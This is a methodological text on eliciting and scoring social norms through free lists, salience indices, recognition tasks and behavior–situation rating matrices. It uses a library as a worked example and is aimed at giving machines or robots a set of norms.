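One answer also tends to lead to another like it. "No eating" brings up "no drinking" and then "no chewing gum", and the respondent has used half the time before thinking about noise. Gum comes third because it is related to food, not because people care much about it. Quinlan found that broad topics encourage this clustering and cause people to omit items, and recommends a series of lists on narrower topics. In a library, respondents could make one list for coming in, one for sitting at the reading tables and one for the checkout desk.

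The wording of the question affects which norms people consider. Malle found that people take "forbidden" to be stronger than "frowned upon", so a visitor asked what is forbidden might list smoking but leave out taking the chair next to a stranger when other tables are free. The replication does not settle whether wording has this effect, because two wordings can produce lists of similar length that contain different norms. In their robotics paper, Malle and colleagues propose asking separately for actions that are "required" and actions that are merely "suggested". A designer would then learn something about deontic force from the lists.

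A vague question can also get answers at different levels of detail. Gatewood gives four example lists of five "kinds of American cars". One consists of makes, two mostly or entirely of models, and the last of types such as "minivan" and "sedan". A question about library rules could similarly get "be considerate" from one person, "keep quiet" from another and "put your phone on vibrate" from a third, although all three may be thinking of a ringing phone.

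The most general answers, such as "be respectful", apply in almost any public place, and a machine cannot act on them until somebody spells them out. The researcher can discourage them by asking in the instructions for "things that another person could see or hear you do". If they appear anyway, she should record them and, once the list is complete, ask, "What would someone at this table do that wasn't respectful?" The answer, perhaps "spread their stuff over the whole table", is the norm she needs. If many lists are short or vague, the question probably needs rewriting.

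### Getting longer lists

People leave things out because they forget them or because they don't realize that the researcher wants everything. Brewer (2002), in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, recommends three remedies:

- **Nonspecific prompts.** The interviewer asks "What else are you not allowed to do here?" and repeats the question until the respondent insists that there is nothing more.
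- **Reading back.** The interviewer reads the whole list aloud and asks whether anything is missing.
- **Using the answers as cues.** The interviewer takes each item in turn: "You said no eating. Are there other rules like that one?"

Brewer concludes that these techniques substantially increase the number of items listed by each person and by the sample as a whole. Since none of them requires the interviewer to know the subject, they also carry little risk of suggesting norms to the respondent. The third technique uses the same chains of association that distort an open list. *Free-Listed Items are Effective Cues for Eliciting Additional Items in Semantic Domains* (Rinaldi, 2002) tested it on lists of fruits and drugs, comparing it with a version that used letters of the alphabet as cues.

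The most detailed figures concern people's memory for other people. *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (Brewer, 2000) reviewed studies in which respondents named their friends, colleagues or other contacts. When employees listed their coworkers, nonspecific prompts added an average of 4% in one round of interviews and 16% in another, but only 11 and 7 people were prompted. When 156 people named their sexual and drug-injection partners, nonspecific prompts yielded about 5% of all the partners named, and reading the list back with further prompts yielded another 5%. Other researchers gave 86 adults the list of names they had mentioned and repeated several of the original questions, which added 34%.

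Respondents are also poor judges of when their lists are complete. Four women who were asked to recall their high school classmates said after a few minutes that they could think of no more. The interviewers pressed them to continue, and the women recalled the vast majority of their names after that point, over several sessions. Long lists can be incomplete too. In an Australian dormitory, students who listed more friends also tended to forget more (r = 0.44).

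It is uncertain how far these percentages apply to norms. Where researchers could check names against a record, such as a yearbook for classmates, they found few false ones, but library norms have no such record. A respondent pressed for a tenth rule might offer "no running" even though she has never seen anyone run in a library or heard anyone object to it. Prompting is therefore worth the extra minutes mainly because it supplies candidate norms, which the researcher can then put to other respondents.

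The interviewer should mark every answer that came after a prompt, because its position in the list no longer shows how readily the norm came to mind. Also, if only some respondents are prompted, the prompting alone will make their lists longer. In a web survey, the simplest way to keep prompted answers separate is to save the open list when the time runs out, show it to the respondent on a new page with the question "Is anything missing?", and store the additions separately.

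## Scoring free lists with salience indices

A researcher who asks twenty visitors what they may not do in a library can easily get fifty different answers, and she has to decide which ones to follow up. She usually ranks them by a salience index, which combines how many people list an item with how early they list it. Coders first give different wordings of the same norm a common label, and she then calculates the index from the unprompted answers alone.

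### Where the method comes from

Free-listing began in cognitive anthropology, which studies how the members of a culture organize what they know. Romney and D'Andrade used it for English kin terms in 1964, and others later used it for animals, wildflowers and color names. Of the later subjects that Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane mention, the closest to norms are what people think gods like and dislike, and what they think makes a person good or bad. Health researchers have since taken up the method. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* reports a database search that found two articles on free-listing from 1999 and a cumulative total of 361 by 2019.

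*The natural place to begin*, a study of how the Waorani of Ecuador think about animals, divides the assumption behind the method into two parts: an item is more salient if more people name it, and if they name it earlier. Salient items are then assumed to be central to what the group knows. This is plausible for kin terms, since almost everyone thinks of "mother" before "second cousin". But a norm can also be central because people insist on it or because breaking it does serious harm, and neither necessarily brings it to mind quickly.

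### Smith's S, worked by hand

The most common index is Smith's S, which the anthropologist J. J. Smith published in 1993. It starts with a score for each item on each respondent's list. If the list has n items and the item is in position k, its score is

(n + 1 − k)/n.

The first item on a list of n items scores 1 and the last scores 1/n. Smith's S is the mean of an item's scores over all respondents, counting zero for anyone who did not list it. It equals 1 only if everyone lists the item first.

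Suppose five visitors list what they are not allowed to do in a library.

| List | Score for "eat" | Score for "talk loudly" |
|---|---|---|
| talk loudly, eat, run | 2/3 | 1 |
| eat, talk loudly | 1 | 1/2 |
| talk loudly, phone call, eat, damage books | 1/2 | 1 |
| phone call, talk loudly | 0 | 1/2 |
| eat | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean (Smith's S)** | **0.63** | **0.60** |

Eating scores slightly higher than loud talk. Anyone who repeats the calculation should check the formula, because *Practical Guidance* prints a version without the "+ 1". That version gives the last item on a list a score of zero, as if the respondent had never mentioned it, so the fifth visitor's only answer scores zero. Eating then falls to 0.22 and loud talk to 0.28, which reverses their order.

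### Sutrop's index and later proposals

The linguist Urmas Sutrop proposed an alternative in 2001, which researchers still use, for example in *Nahua biocultural richness*, a study of what Nahua people in Mexico know about reptiles and amphibians. The index is

F/(N × mean position),

where F is the number of people who list the item, N is the number of respondents, and the mean position covers only the lists that include the item. Four of the five visitors listed eating, in positions 2, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.75. The index is therefore 4/(5 × 1.75), or 0.46. Four also listed loud talk, in positions 1, 2, 1 and 2, so its index is 4/(5 × 1.5), or 0.53.

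| Prohibition | Listed by | Mean position | Smith's S | Sutrop's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 4 of 5 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Talk loudly | 4 of 5 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Make a phone call | 2 of 5 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Run | 1 of 5 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Damage books | 1 of 5 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two indices rank loud talk and eating in opposite orders because Smith's S measures an item's position relative to the length of the list, while Sutrop's index uses the position itself. Loud talk twice came second in a list of two, and Smith's S scored it 1/2 each time, the same score eating got for coming third in a list of four. In Sutrop's index, second place counts for more than third regardless of list length.

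Neither treatment is clearly right for norms. Smith's S scores the second of two answers as an afterthought, which is doubtful if the respondent ran out of time. A slow typist's second answer might score 0.5 on a list of two and a fast typist's 0.9 on a list of ten, although both thought of the norm equally soon. Sutrop's index avoids this problem but depends heavily on the first few places. If everyone lists an item, its index drops from 1 to 0.5 when it moves from first to second place on every list, but only from 0.11 to 0.10 when it moves from ninth to tenth.

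Robbins, Nolan and Chen (2017), in *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks*, proposed a third index, B′, and illustrated it with foods listed by Marshallese migrants. B′ also combines frequency and position, but it runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so that researchers can compare studies with different list lengths and numbers of respondents. For example, they could compare a library where people list six norms with a clinic where they list ten.

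In *Two Indices Are Better than One*, Bimler and Uusküla (2021) argue against relying on a single score. Using lists of colors, animals and body parts, they show that the relationship between frequency and mean position is imperfect and nonlinear, and suggest plotting each item on both measures. In the library example, the plot would show that phone calls were listed as early as loud talk, but by half as many people. A norm that few people list, but list early, may belong to a subgroup. The two people who listed phone calls might, for instance, be students preparing for exams, which the researcher could not tell from the score of 0.35.

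### Repeated items, broad labels and long lists

The same norm may appear twice in a respondent's list, usually because coders have merged two of her answers. For example, if she writes "shout, eat, talk loudly" and the coders give "shout" and "talk loudly" one label, that label appears in positions 1 and 3, with scores of 1 and 1/3. The software by Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane can keep the first mention (1), average the two (0.67) or add them (1.33). The sum exceeds 1, the maximum for a single list, and the program reports an error. Keeping the first mention is the natural choice, since an item comes to mind when the respondent first writes it down. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* also kept the first mention after sorting its answers into 27 categories.

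This prevents double counting within a list, but broad labels still score higher than narrow ones. If the coders group loud talk and phone calls as "noise", the five visitors' scores for noise are 1, 1/2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.70, which ranks noise above eating even though the visitors' answers are the same. The researcher should therefore check whether the top items are just those with the broadest labels before drawing conclusions from a ranking.

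Respondents who give longer lists also have more influence on the ranking, because the scores on a list of n items add up to (n + 1)/2. A visitor who lists nine prohibitions contributes 5 points, and one who lists a single prohibition contributes 1. Some researchers rescale the scores so that each respondent's add up to 1, as Ng and Cauchi (2026) did in *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* with lists of foods from 399 adults. In the library example, rescaling gives the fifth visitor's only answer far more weight than any other and puts eating (0.44) ahead of loud talk (0.31). Rescaling makes sense if each respondent should have an equal say in the ranking. It is harder to justify when lists are short because people ran out of time, and the rescaled scores can't be compared with ordinary values of S.

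### How far to trust a score

Most studies report S as a single number, without showing how much it might change with other respondents. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend creating many hypothetical samples from the data, calculating S in each, and using the spread of the results to form an interval.

The simpler way to do this is bootstrapping. From N respondents, the computer draws N at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates S for this new sample and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With five visitors there are only 3,125 possible draws, few enough to calculate the interval exactly. It runs from 0.30 to 0.93 for eating and from 0.30 to 0.90 for loud talk. Eating has the higher score in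 53% of the draws, loud talk in 42%, and they tie in the rest. The two indices disagree on which item comes first, but five lists are too few to settle the order. For such comparisons the computer must draw whole lists rather than single answers, to preserve the record of who named both items.

The other way is Bayesian regression. The scores for one item typically include many zeros, from people who did not list it, some ones, from people who listed it first, and fractions in between. Major-Smith and Purzycki's program *R/SalienceZOIB.R* fits a zero-one-inflated beta distribution, which is designed for this pattern. The model estimates what share of the scores are zeros or ones, what share of those are ones, and the average and spread of the fractions. By default, the program then simulates 4,000 new samples from the model and calculates S in each. Each simulated sample is the same size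 as the original, so the resulting interval shows where S might fall if somebody repeated the study. This interval is wider than one for the score in the whole community, so it helps to say which one is being reported.

Neither method can score a norm that nobody listed or correct for asking the wrong mix of people. If 20 patients and 10 nurses make lists for a clinic, and every nurse but no patient begins with "don't discuss a case in the corridor", that rule scores 0.33 overall and 1 among the nurses. It is better to score the groups separately and then compare them. *Comparative cultural salience* (Thompson and Zhang, 2006) describes procedures for this.

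There is encouraging evidence that the top of a ranking is reliable. Wagner's five sets of lists about music included two from the same people on different occasions. He found the same leading terms in all five sets, and samples that were more alike in language, time, place and participants gave more similar answers, as one would expect if the lists reflect shared knowledge rather than chance. For norms, the closest evidence is the replication by Malle and colleagues, which reproduced the differences between prescriptions and prohibitions, but they did not report whether the same norms ranked highest. A researcher can make a rough check by randomly dividing her respondents in half and comparing the ten highest-scoring norms in each group.

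### Salient norms and important norms

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Malle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between a norm's position and agreement on it, so position accounts for only about 7% (the square of 0.26) of the variation in agreement. The calculation included only the ten most common norms for each scene and type, and leaving out the rare ones may have weakened the correlation. Even so, the weak correlation strengthens the case for reporting position and frequency separately rather than merging them into one number.

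The correlation is also weak evidence about importance in the ordinary sense, because Malle and colleagues measured importance by agreement. A stronger correlation would have shown that common norms come to mind early, but not that people care more about them.

Sousa, Soldati and colleagues (2016), in *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory*, asked about importance directly, although for medicinal plants rather than norms. In a rural community in northeastern Brazil, 96 adults listed the plants they knew. Six months later, 86 of them ranked the plants on their own lists by importance. Across 117 plants, salience in the free lists closely matched salience in the rankings, and the reported test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.87. Part of this match was inevitable because people ranked only plants they had already listed, so the number of people who named a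 plant affected both scores. The result shows that plants at the top of the lists were important to the people who named them, but not that the plants they left out were unimportant.

The same study found that recent experience affects the order in which people list items. The first half of people's lists contained an average of 2.9 plants that they had used, or seen someone use, within the past year, and the second half contained 2.4. The difference is small, but norms could show a similar effect. A visitor whom a librarian told off last week for taking a phone call will probably list phone calls first. Norms that people seldom apply, including nearly all the rules for emergencies, would be pushed furthest down the list.

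Sousa and colleagues conclude that free lists capture what is important locally, at least over the past year. *Transformation of traditional knowledge of medicinal plants*, a study of Tyrolean emigrants to Australia, Brazil and Peru, treats its lists more cautiously, as evidence of what people know about plants, not of the plants' practical importance. The cautious reading is safer for norms. In the library example, "damage books" has the lowest score on both indices, although most visitors would surely object more to someone tearing out a page than to someone eating a sandwich. A researcher who wants to know a norm's deontic force should ask about it directly instead of inferring it from salience.

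A rule with a low score can still have wide support. In the recognition task, nearly everyone endorsed prescriptions that many respondents had left off their lists. A low score also doesn't make a rule safe for a machine to ignore. Few patients asked about a clinic's waiting room would think of "don't silence another patient's alarm", but a robot that silenced one could kill someone.

### Where to draw the line

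A ranking of fifty prohibitions usually ends in a long tail of items that only one or two people mentioned, and researchers cut it off in several ways. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* displays only items with an S above 0.10. Other studies report the top five. *Practical Guidance* recommends plotting the scores in descending order (a scree plot) and cutting the list at the "elbow" where the curve levels off.

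Ng and Cauchi acknowledge that finding the elbow requires judgment. Their six salient favorite foods had scores of 0.204, 0.148, 0.090, 0.063, 0.036 and 0.036, and another analyst might have stopped after the fourth. A researcher can choose a fixed threshold before seeing the data, but it does not transfer well between studies. Only two of these six foods would pass the 0.10 threshold, largely because rescaling lowers the scores. The number of respondents matters too. Each person can contribute at most 1 to the total, so S cannot exceed the share of people who listed the item. With 20 respondents, an item needs at least three mentions to score above 0.10, however early they come.

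A cut-off is a defensible way to choose which norms to study further. If a researcher has room for 25 behaviors in her next questionnaire, she can fill 20 places with the highest-scoring norms, treating items whose intervals include the cut-off as tied rather than excluding them over a difference in the second decimal place. She should reserve the other five for norms that scored low or never came up but would have serious consequences if broken, and ask librarians or nurses to nominate them without seeing the ranking. She should also report the full list, with each item's number of mentions and mean position, so that others can choose a different cut-off. But she shouldn't delete a rule from the machine's norm set, or mark the action it forbids as permitted, just because too few people thought of the rule within a minute.

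## Finding the norms that people do not list

The five visitors in the scoring example listed eating, loud talk, phone calls, running and damage to books. None of them wrote that a visitor must not read a neighbor's screen, sit next to a stranger when other tables are free, or set fire to the newspapers. With more time, they might have listed the rule about screens, but probably not the one about fire. Tacit norms are those that people follow and enforce but do not report when asked to list the rules. People leave them out for at least four reasons, and how to elicit them depends on the reason.

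### Why a norm goes unlisted

Sometimes respondents unintentionally leave out a norm because the forbidden act never comes to mind, as with the burning newspapers or Malle and colleagues' example of murder at the beach.

Other rules do occur to her but seem too obvious to mention. People usually tell each other things the listener might not know, and a researcher has presumably been in a library before. *Исследование привычных оснований повседневных действий*, the Russian translation of sociologist Harold Garfinkel's (1967) essay on the routine grounds of everyday activities, describes how badly people react when they have to spell out the obvious. Garfinkel had 23 students ask friends and acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tire, one student asked what she meant. She was stunned, and then told the student it was a stupid question. A library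 visitor may similarly leave out the rule against stealing books because she assumes the researcher wants a less stupid answer.

People can also overlook norms that they follow out of habit. A visitor who has lowered her voice at the door for thirty years may no longer notice that she does it, let alone that others expect it. Garfinkel also had 33 students imagine that they were boarders in their own homes and watch their families for up to an hour. Many of the students disliked becoming aware of how people handled cutlery, opened a door or greeted each other.

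The same students noticed quarrels and unfriendliness, and often added that their reports gave a false picture because the family was really very happy. Embarrassment like this can also shorten a list of norms, because respondents leave out rules they think of but would rather not write down. In a library, such a rule might be about body odor, and in a clinic, about staring at another patient's rash.

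The best way to elicit a missing rule depends on why the respondent left it out. If the respondent never thought of it, as may happen with a rule against arson, the researcher can mention it. If it seemed too obvious to state, the respondent needs a listener who might really not know it, such as a small child or a robot. For habits, it helps to go through the visit one movement at a time. For embarrassing rules, the researcher can ask in private about other people's conduct. To find out which reason applies, the researcher can show respondents a rule missing from their lists and ask why they left it out. Answers such as "Well, obviously" and "I never thought of that" point to different reasons. But a person who was too embarrassed to write a rule down may also be too embarrassed to explain why.

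### Rules that become visible when somebody breaks them

Garfinkel held that people can say little or nothing about their background expectations when asked. To see these expectations, one has to be a stranger to ordinary life or find some way to step back from it. Garfinkel did this by having students disrupt everyday situations.

In the best-known exercise, Garfinkel told 49 students to behave at home like boarders for 15 minutes to an hour. They were to be polite, use formal address and speak only when spoken to. Five refused, one because her mother had a heart condition. Four tried without success, two because the family took it as a joke. In the other 40 cases the families were baffled, and many were angry. Harvey (2012), in the online research methods guide *Researching the Real World*, quotes one student's sister, who responded to the explanation with "We're not rats, you know." Another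 student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she would mind if he had a snack from the refrigerator. She was furious, because he had been helping himself for years.

That family would probably not have listed "don't ask before opening the refrigerator" among the rules of the house. The students' conduct would also have been good manners in a boarding house, so a researcher could not have predicted the trouble from general ideas about politeness. Garfinkel regarded these exercises as demonstrations to help a sluggish imagination, not strictly as experiments. The students chose the moment and wrote the reports. Their accounts are good evidence that people enforce expectations they have never stated, but they don't show how many such expectations a household has.

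The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried a similar idea on the New York subway in 1972 and counted the results, which he later wrote up with John Sabini. Ten students worked in pairs on crowded trains, with one asking seated riders for their seats and the other observing. When the students simply said "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" to 41 riders, 68% got up or moved over. About 50% complied when the student handed over a written request, 42% when they had first overheard the student ask someone whether such a request would be all right, and 38% when the student said she couldn't read her book standing up. The reporter Michael Luo later interviewed several of the students for *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (2004).

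The evidence of a norm against asking for a seat comes from the people who had to ask, since the 68% alone would suggest that asking is perfectly acceptable. The first volunteer had promised 20 trials and gave up after 14. Milgram tried it himself, could not get the words out, and needed several attempts. One student was afraid she would throw up, and later wondered whether riders had given her the seat because she looked sick. If riders did make up such excuses for the students, that would explain why giving a trivial reason worked less well than giving none.

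Students knew the rule existed without having to break it. An earlier class had recoiled when Milgram suggested the idea, and a former student from the Bronx told Luo that she "knew, you don't do this". So people can recognize some tacit norms immediately when someone names the act, even if they would never have brought it up themselves. But neither Garfinkel nor Milgram compared the breaches with a free list, so it is a guess, though a fairly safe one, that riders would have left this rule out.

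A survey researcher can't easily send assistants to break norms in a library, but she can ask respondents to imagine a breach. For example, she might ask, "You walk up to a stranger at this table and ask for her chair. What happens?" The answers will be better evidence that a norm exists than of how binding it is, because people can underestimate how hard a norm is to break until they try. Milgram dismissed his students' fears about asking subway riders for their seats, then froze when he tried to ask for one himself.

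### What recognition adds

In their second study, Malle and colleagues named the acts for people instead of waiting for them to come to mind. They recruited 360 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them four of the eight scenes from the listing study. Below each picture, 14 actions appeared one at a time in random order, and respondents pressed a key for "yes" or "no", with no time limit. Each person answered the same question throughout, in one of two wordings:

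- "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Should you do this here?"
- "Are you allowed to do this here?" or "Are you permitted to do this here?"
- "Are you not allowed to do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?"

Seven of the 14 actions were local, meaning that people in the first study had often listed them for that scene when asked the same type of question. The other seven were nonlocal, taken from the most common answers for other scenes.

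Of the 350 people who finished, the researchers excluded 11 because most of their answers were impossibly fast or very slow. They also excluded 17 who said "yes" to five or fewer of the 28 local actions, leaving 322. The second exclusion raises the local "yes" rates slightly. It raises the rates for prohibitions by more if most of the 17 had misread the awkwardly worded question "Are you not allowed to do this here?"

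| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to local actions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| "Yes" to nonlocal actions | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Time to say "yes", local (ms) | 1,087 | 1,095 | 1,522 |
| Time to say "yes", nonlocal (ms) | 1,330 | 1,318 | 1,374 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.44 | not reported | 0.50 |

The statistic d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between how strongly local and nonlocal actions strike respondents as covered by a norm, so 0 means that they cannot tell the two apart. It is calculated as

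d′ = z("yes" rate for local actions) − z("yes" rate for nonlocal actions),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For prohibitions, z(0.83) is 0.95 and z(0.68) is 0.47. The difference of 0.48 is close to the published average.

The local rows show that recognition tasks recover norms that individual respondents leave off their lists. In the listing task, 30% to 75% of respondents named each of a scene's five most common prescriptions and permissions. When other people saw the common norms, they accepted nearly all of them.

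The reaction times fit the idea that prohibitions come to mind only when somebody considers the act. People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones, perhaps because the picture had already brought them to mind. Answers about local prohibitions, however, were slower than answers about nonlocal ones. Malle and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal and suspect a fluke, since an ongoing replication with new scenes found equally slow answers for both. The "not" in "not allowed" accounts for only part of the slowness, because answers to "forbidden" came about 100 milliseconds sooner but were still slower than answers to any question about prescriptions or permissions.

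The nonlocal rows give reason for caution about "yes" answers. Respondents said "yes" to half of the nonlocal prescriptions and two thirds of the nonlocal prohibitions, although these came from lists for other places. Some of these answers may be right. A restaurant customer might reasonably accept "wash your hands", even though it belongs on a list for a public restroom. In other cases, respondents may simply have agreed to a norm that nobody would have raised. Someone asked whether running is forbidden in a boardroom may never have considered the question, and may say "yes" because running there would look odd. Respondents did lean toward "yes". The study's measure of response bias averaged 0.37 for prescriptions and 0.71 for prohibitions, where 1 appears to be neutral and lower values mean a stronger tendency to say "yes".

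Malle and colleagues argue that d′ is low for prohibitions because people have difficulty telling local from nonlocal ones, and not just because many prohibitions hold in many places. Their figures can't show whether this is right, because the calculation treats every "yes" to a nonlocal action as an error, even if the action is forbidden in both places. Someone who knew all the rules would also get a low d′ if most of the nonlocal prohibitions also applied locally.

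The task has another limit for a researcher looking for tacit norms. Every action in it came from somebody's list, so it could not reveal a norm that nobody had listed for any scene.

### Free lists and rating scales from the same people

If people accept many norms that they don't list, a person's list may be a poor guide to how she would rate the same items. Bendixen and Purzycki tested this for religious beliefs in *Cognitive and cultural models in psychological science* (2023). They compared the same people's responses to a free-list task and a rating scale, in a cross-cultural sample, and found no reliable statistical association between the two.

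One possible reason is that a score from a free list depends on what else the person listed. In *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of 15 cultures, people listed what angers a locally important god. Coders sorted the answers into twelve categories, and each person's score was the proportion of their answers that were moral, such as hurting others. Someone who listed theft and four neglected rituals would score 0.2, but might still give the highest possible rating to a statement that the god cares about theft.

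Finding no association does not prove that none exists, and beliefs about gods differ from rules about chairs. But the result gives a researcher good reason not to assume that a visitor who doesn't mention the rule against phone calls would give it a low rating.

### Ways to recover the missing norms

The following procedures are proposals based on why people leave norms out. Only the first closely resembles a task that Malle and colleagues tried.

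To find norms that people do not list, a researcher can take common norms from similar places, such as a museum, a bookstore and the quiet car of a train, and ask library visitors whether each one applies at the reading tables. This takes little effort and can find rules that seem too obvious to mention in a library but not on a train. It can't find norms that people leave unsaid everywhere, and some people may say "yes" without really agreeing. To measure how often that happens, she can include a few norms that make no sense in a library. Malle and colleagues left such items, like checking out books in a public bathroom, out of their study. She can also ask one group whether an action is forbidden and another whether it is allowed. If 60% of each group say "yes", and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, some of those answers must be mere agreement.

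Researchers can ask for stories of violations and embarrassment, with questions such as "Tell me about a time when somebody in this room did something that made people look up." Milgram's former students still remembered their subway rides vividly after three decades, so a breach can be easier to recall than a rule. But the stories will favor dramatic events, and a norm that nobody breaks produces no stories. They also leave the rule open to interpretation. The mother who was angry about the refrigerator may have objected to her son's asking permission, to his making fun of her, or to his behaving strangely in front of guests. The researcher should ask what the person ought to have done instead. When the subject is embarrassing, people more readily tell a story about someone else.

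Based on Garfinkel's argument about strangers, researchers can interview newcomers, such as people who have recently moved from another country or just started using the library. They can report what surprised them and how they learned the proper way to behave. But they notice mainly what is unfamiliar, so they will miss norms they already know from elsewhere, and they may mistake one librarian's quirk for a rule. They also get used to the setting, so researchers should interview them within their first few weeks.

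Researchers can ask staff who correct people, such as librarians, guards and clinic receptionists, "What did you last have to tell somebody not to do?" These staff deal with many violations, including some by people who would never fill in a questionnaire. They hear less about violations that visitors settle with a glare, such as taking the chair next to a stranger. They may also report what the institution wants rather than what visitors demand of each other.

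Researchers can also find unlisted norms by going through the objects in a room and writing down what a person could physically do with each. A visitor could sit on a chair, stand on it, sleep across two of them, reserve one with a coat or carry one home. This is the most dependable way to find norms against acts such as murder and arson. A machine needs these norms because it may consider actions that no visitor would. However, the list gets long. Forty objects with ten actions each make 400 items, which would take about ten minutes to answer at a second and a half per item. Adding three conditions with two values each, such as whether the neighboring tables are empty or full, would raise the total to 3,200. Lists of actions also tend to miss duties, such as giving up a chair to an older reader, because nothing about the chair suggests them.

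For habits, the researcher can also ask people to predict what nearly everyone in the room will do in the next ten minutes, and compare the predictions with the free lists. Behavior that everyone predicts but no one lists may be a norm, or just a common preference. This should work best in places that constrain behavior, such as libraries. *The Search for Predictable Settings* (1985) found that people agreed more about what others would do in settings that were typical of their kind and placed more constraints on behavior.

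### A longer list for the library

Suppose the researcher begins with the five prohibitions from the free lists and uses these procedures to collect 30 more candidates. She then asks three new groups of 20 visitors about them. She asks the first group whether visitors are not allowed to do each thing at the reading tables, the second whether they are allowed to, and the third whether other visitors would mind. The table gives invented counts of "yes" answers for six candidates.

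| Candidate | Source | Not allowed | Allowed | Others would mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a neighbor's screen | Rules for trains | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| Clip one's nails | Story of embarrassment | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Sit next to a stranger when other tables are free | Newcomer | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| Put a book back on the shelf | Staff | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Set fire to a newspaper | Possible actions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
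| Wear a hat | Rules for a church | 6 | 17 | 1 |

She adds the screen, the nails, the chair and the fire, which brings the list to nine prohibitions. She would have missed the chair if she had asked only what is not allowed, because most visitors think first of the library's authority when they hear "allowed". No librarian would intervene over the chair, but 16 of 20 visitors expect other visitors to mind. She drops the hat because only one person expects anybody to care about it, although six called it forbidden.

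Librarians may want visitors to leave books on a cart instead of reshelving them, because a misplaced book is effectively lost, but other visitors don't mind if someone reshelves a book. She therefore records the rule against reshelving as a demand by the staff, separately from the nine prohibitions. She also notes the source of every addition, because the salience ranking covers only the original five prohibitions, not the four new ones.

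The overlap between procedures gives a rough idea of how many norms are still missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. If stories yield 12 norms that pass the check and staff yield 10, with 6 in common, they have found 16 in total. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20, which leaves four to find. This assumes that the two sources miss norms independently. In practice, both will tend to miss norms that nobody breaks or that people are ashamed to discuss, so the true number is probably higher.

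## Rating behaviors across situations

A researcher who has a list of nine prohibitions for the library can ask people to rate the same behaviors in several situations. The ratings show how strongly people object to each violation and which prohibitions also hold on a bus or in a park. The average ratings form a behavior–situation matrix, with a row for each behavior and a column for each situation.

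### The first matrix

Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates to rate 15 behaviors in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each student made 225 ratings. The researchers chose the behaviors from detailed diaries that a group of students kept for a day. They included reading, writing, mumbling, belching, shouting and fighting. The situations included a class, a date, a church, a job interview, an elevator and a dormitory lounge.

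The ratings varied mainly with the behavior and the situation, and much less from student to student. Shared norms would produce this pattern, although the 52 undergraduates may also have given similar ratings because they shared many tastes.

Diaries complement free lists by including things people do without thinking of any rule, such as mumbling. But people seldom do what the norms forbid, so the researcher should add forbidden acts from her own list.

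### Building a matrix for the library

1. Choose the behaviors, for instance the 25 she picked with the help of the salience ranking, and describe each one so that everyone pictures the same act. Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, added short explanations such as "kiss (on the mouth)".
2. Choose the situations. Even if the machine will work only in a library, she needs other places for comparison, because a single column can't show which norms are peculiar to the library.
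3. Word the scale. Price and Bouffard labeled only the two ends. Gelfand and colleagues labeled all six points of theirs, from "extremely inappropriate" (1) to "extremely appropriate" (6). A six-point scale has no neutral middle, so every respondent has to come down on one side.
4. Give each respondent a random part of the cells.
5. Average the ratings in each cell, but keep the individual ratings as well.

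Gelfand and colleagues had everyone rate all 180 of their cells. Later studies spared respondents this. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, most participants rated 10 of 37 behaviors in 5 of 15 situations, or 50 of 555 cells. The number of respondents a researcher needs is

cells × ratings per cell ÷ cells per respondent.

A survey of 25 behaviors in 8 situations has 200 cells, one for each behavior in each situation. If each person rates 10 behaviors in 4 situations, that person fills 40 cells, so getting 40 ratings in every cell takes 200 × 40 ÷ 40 = 200 people.

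An average of forty ratings is usable but not very precise. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), which compares language models' predictions with the US ratings, puts the median standard error of a cell at 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 9. The averages of two cells therefore have to differ by about 0.9 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Halving the error would take four times as many ratings.

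Splitting up the cells also means that few people rate any given pair of them. In the US study, only about three people would have rated both eating on a bus and talking on the phone in church, so researchers can't tell whether people who object to one also object to the other.

Some respondents give high ratings to nearly everything. Random assignment spreads these people roughly evenly over the cells. Gelfand and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers, and the results hardly changed.

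### What belongs to the behavior, the situation and the pairing

Suppose that people rate three behaviors in three situations on the six-point scale. The averages are invented.

| | Library | Restaurant | Park | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Read | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Talk on the phone | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| **Column mean** | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

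The row means show how acceptable each behavior is in general, and the column means show how permissive each place is. If nothing else mattered, the researcher could predict every cell from its row and column:

predicted rating = row mean + column mean − overall mean.

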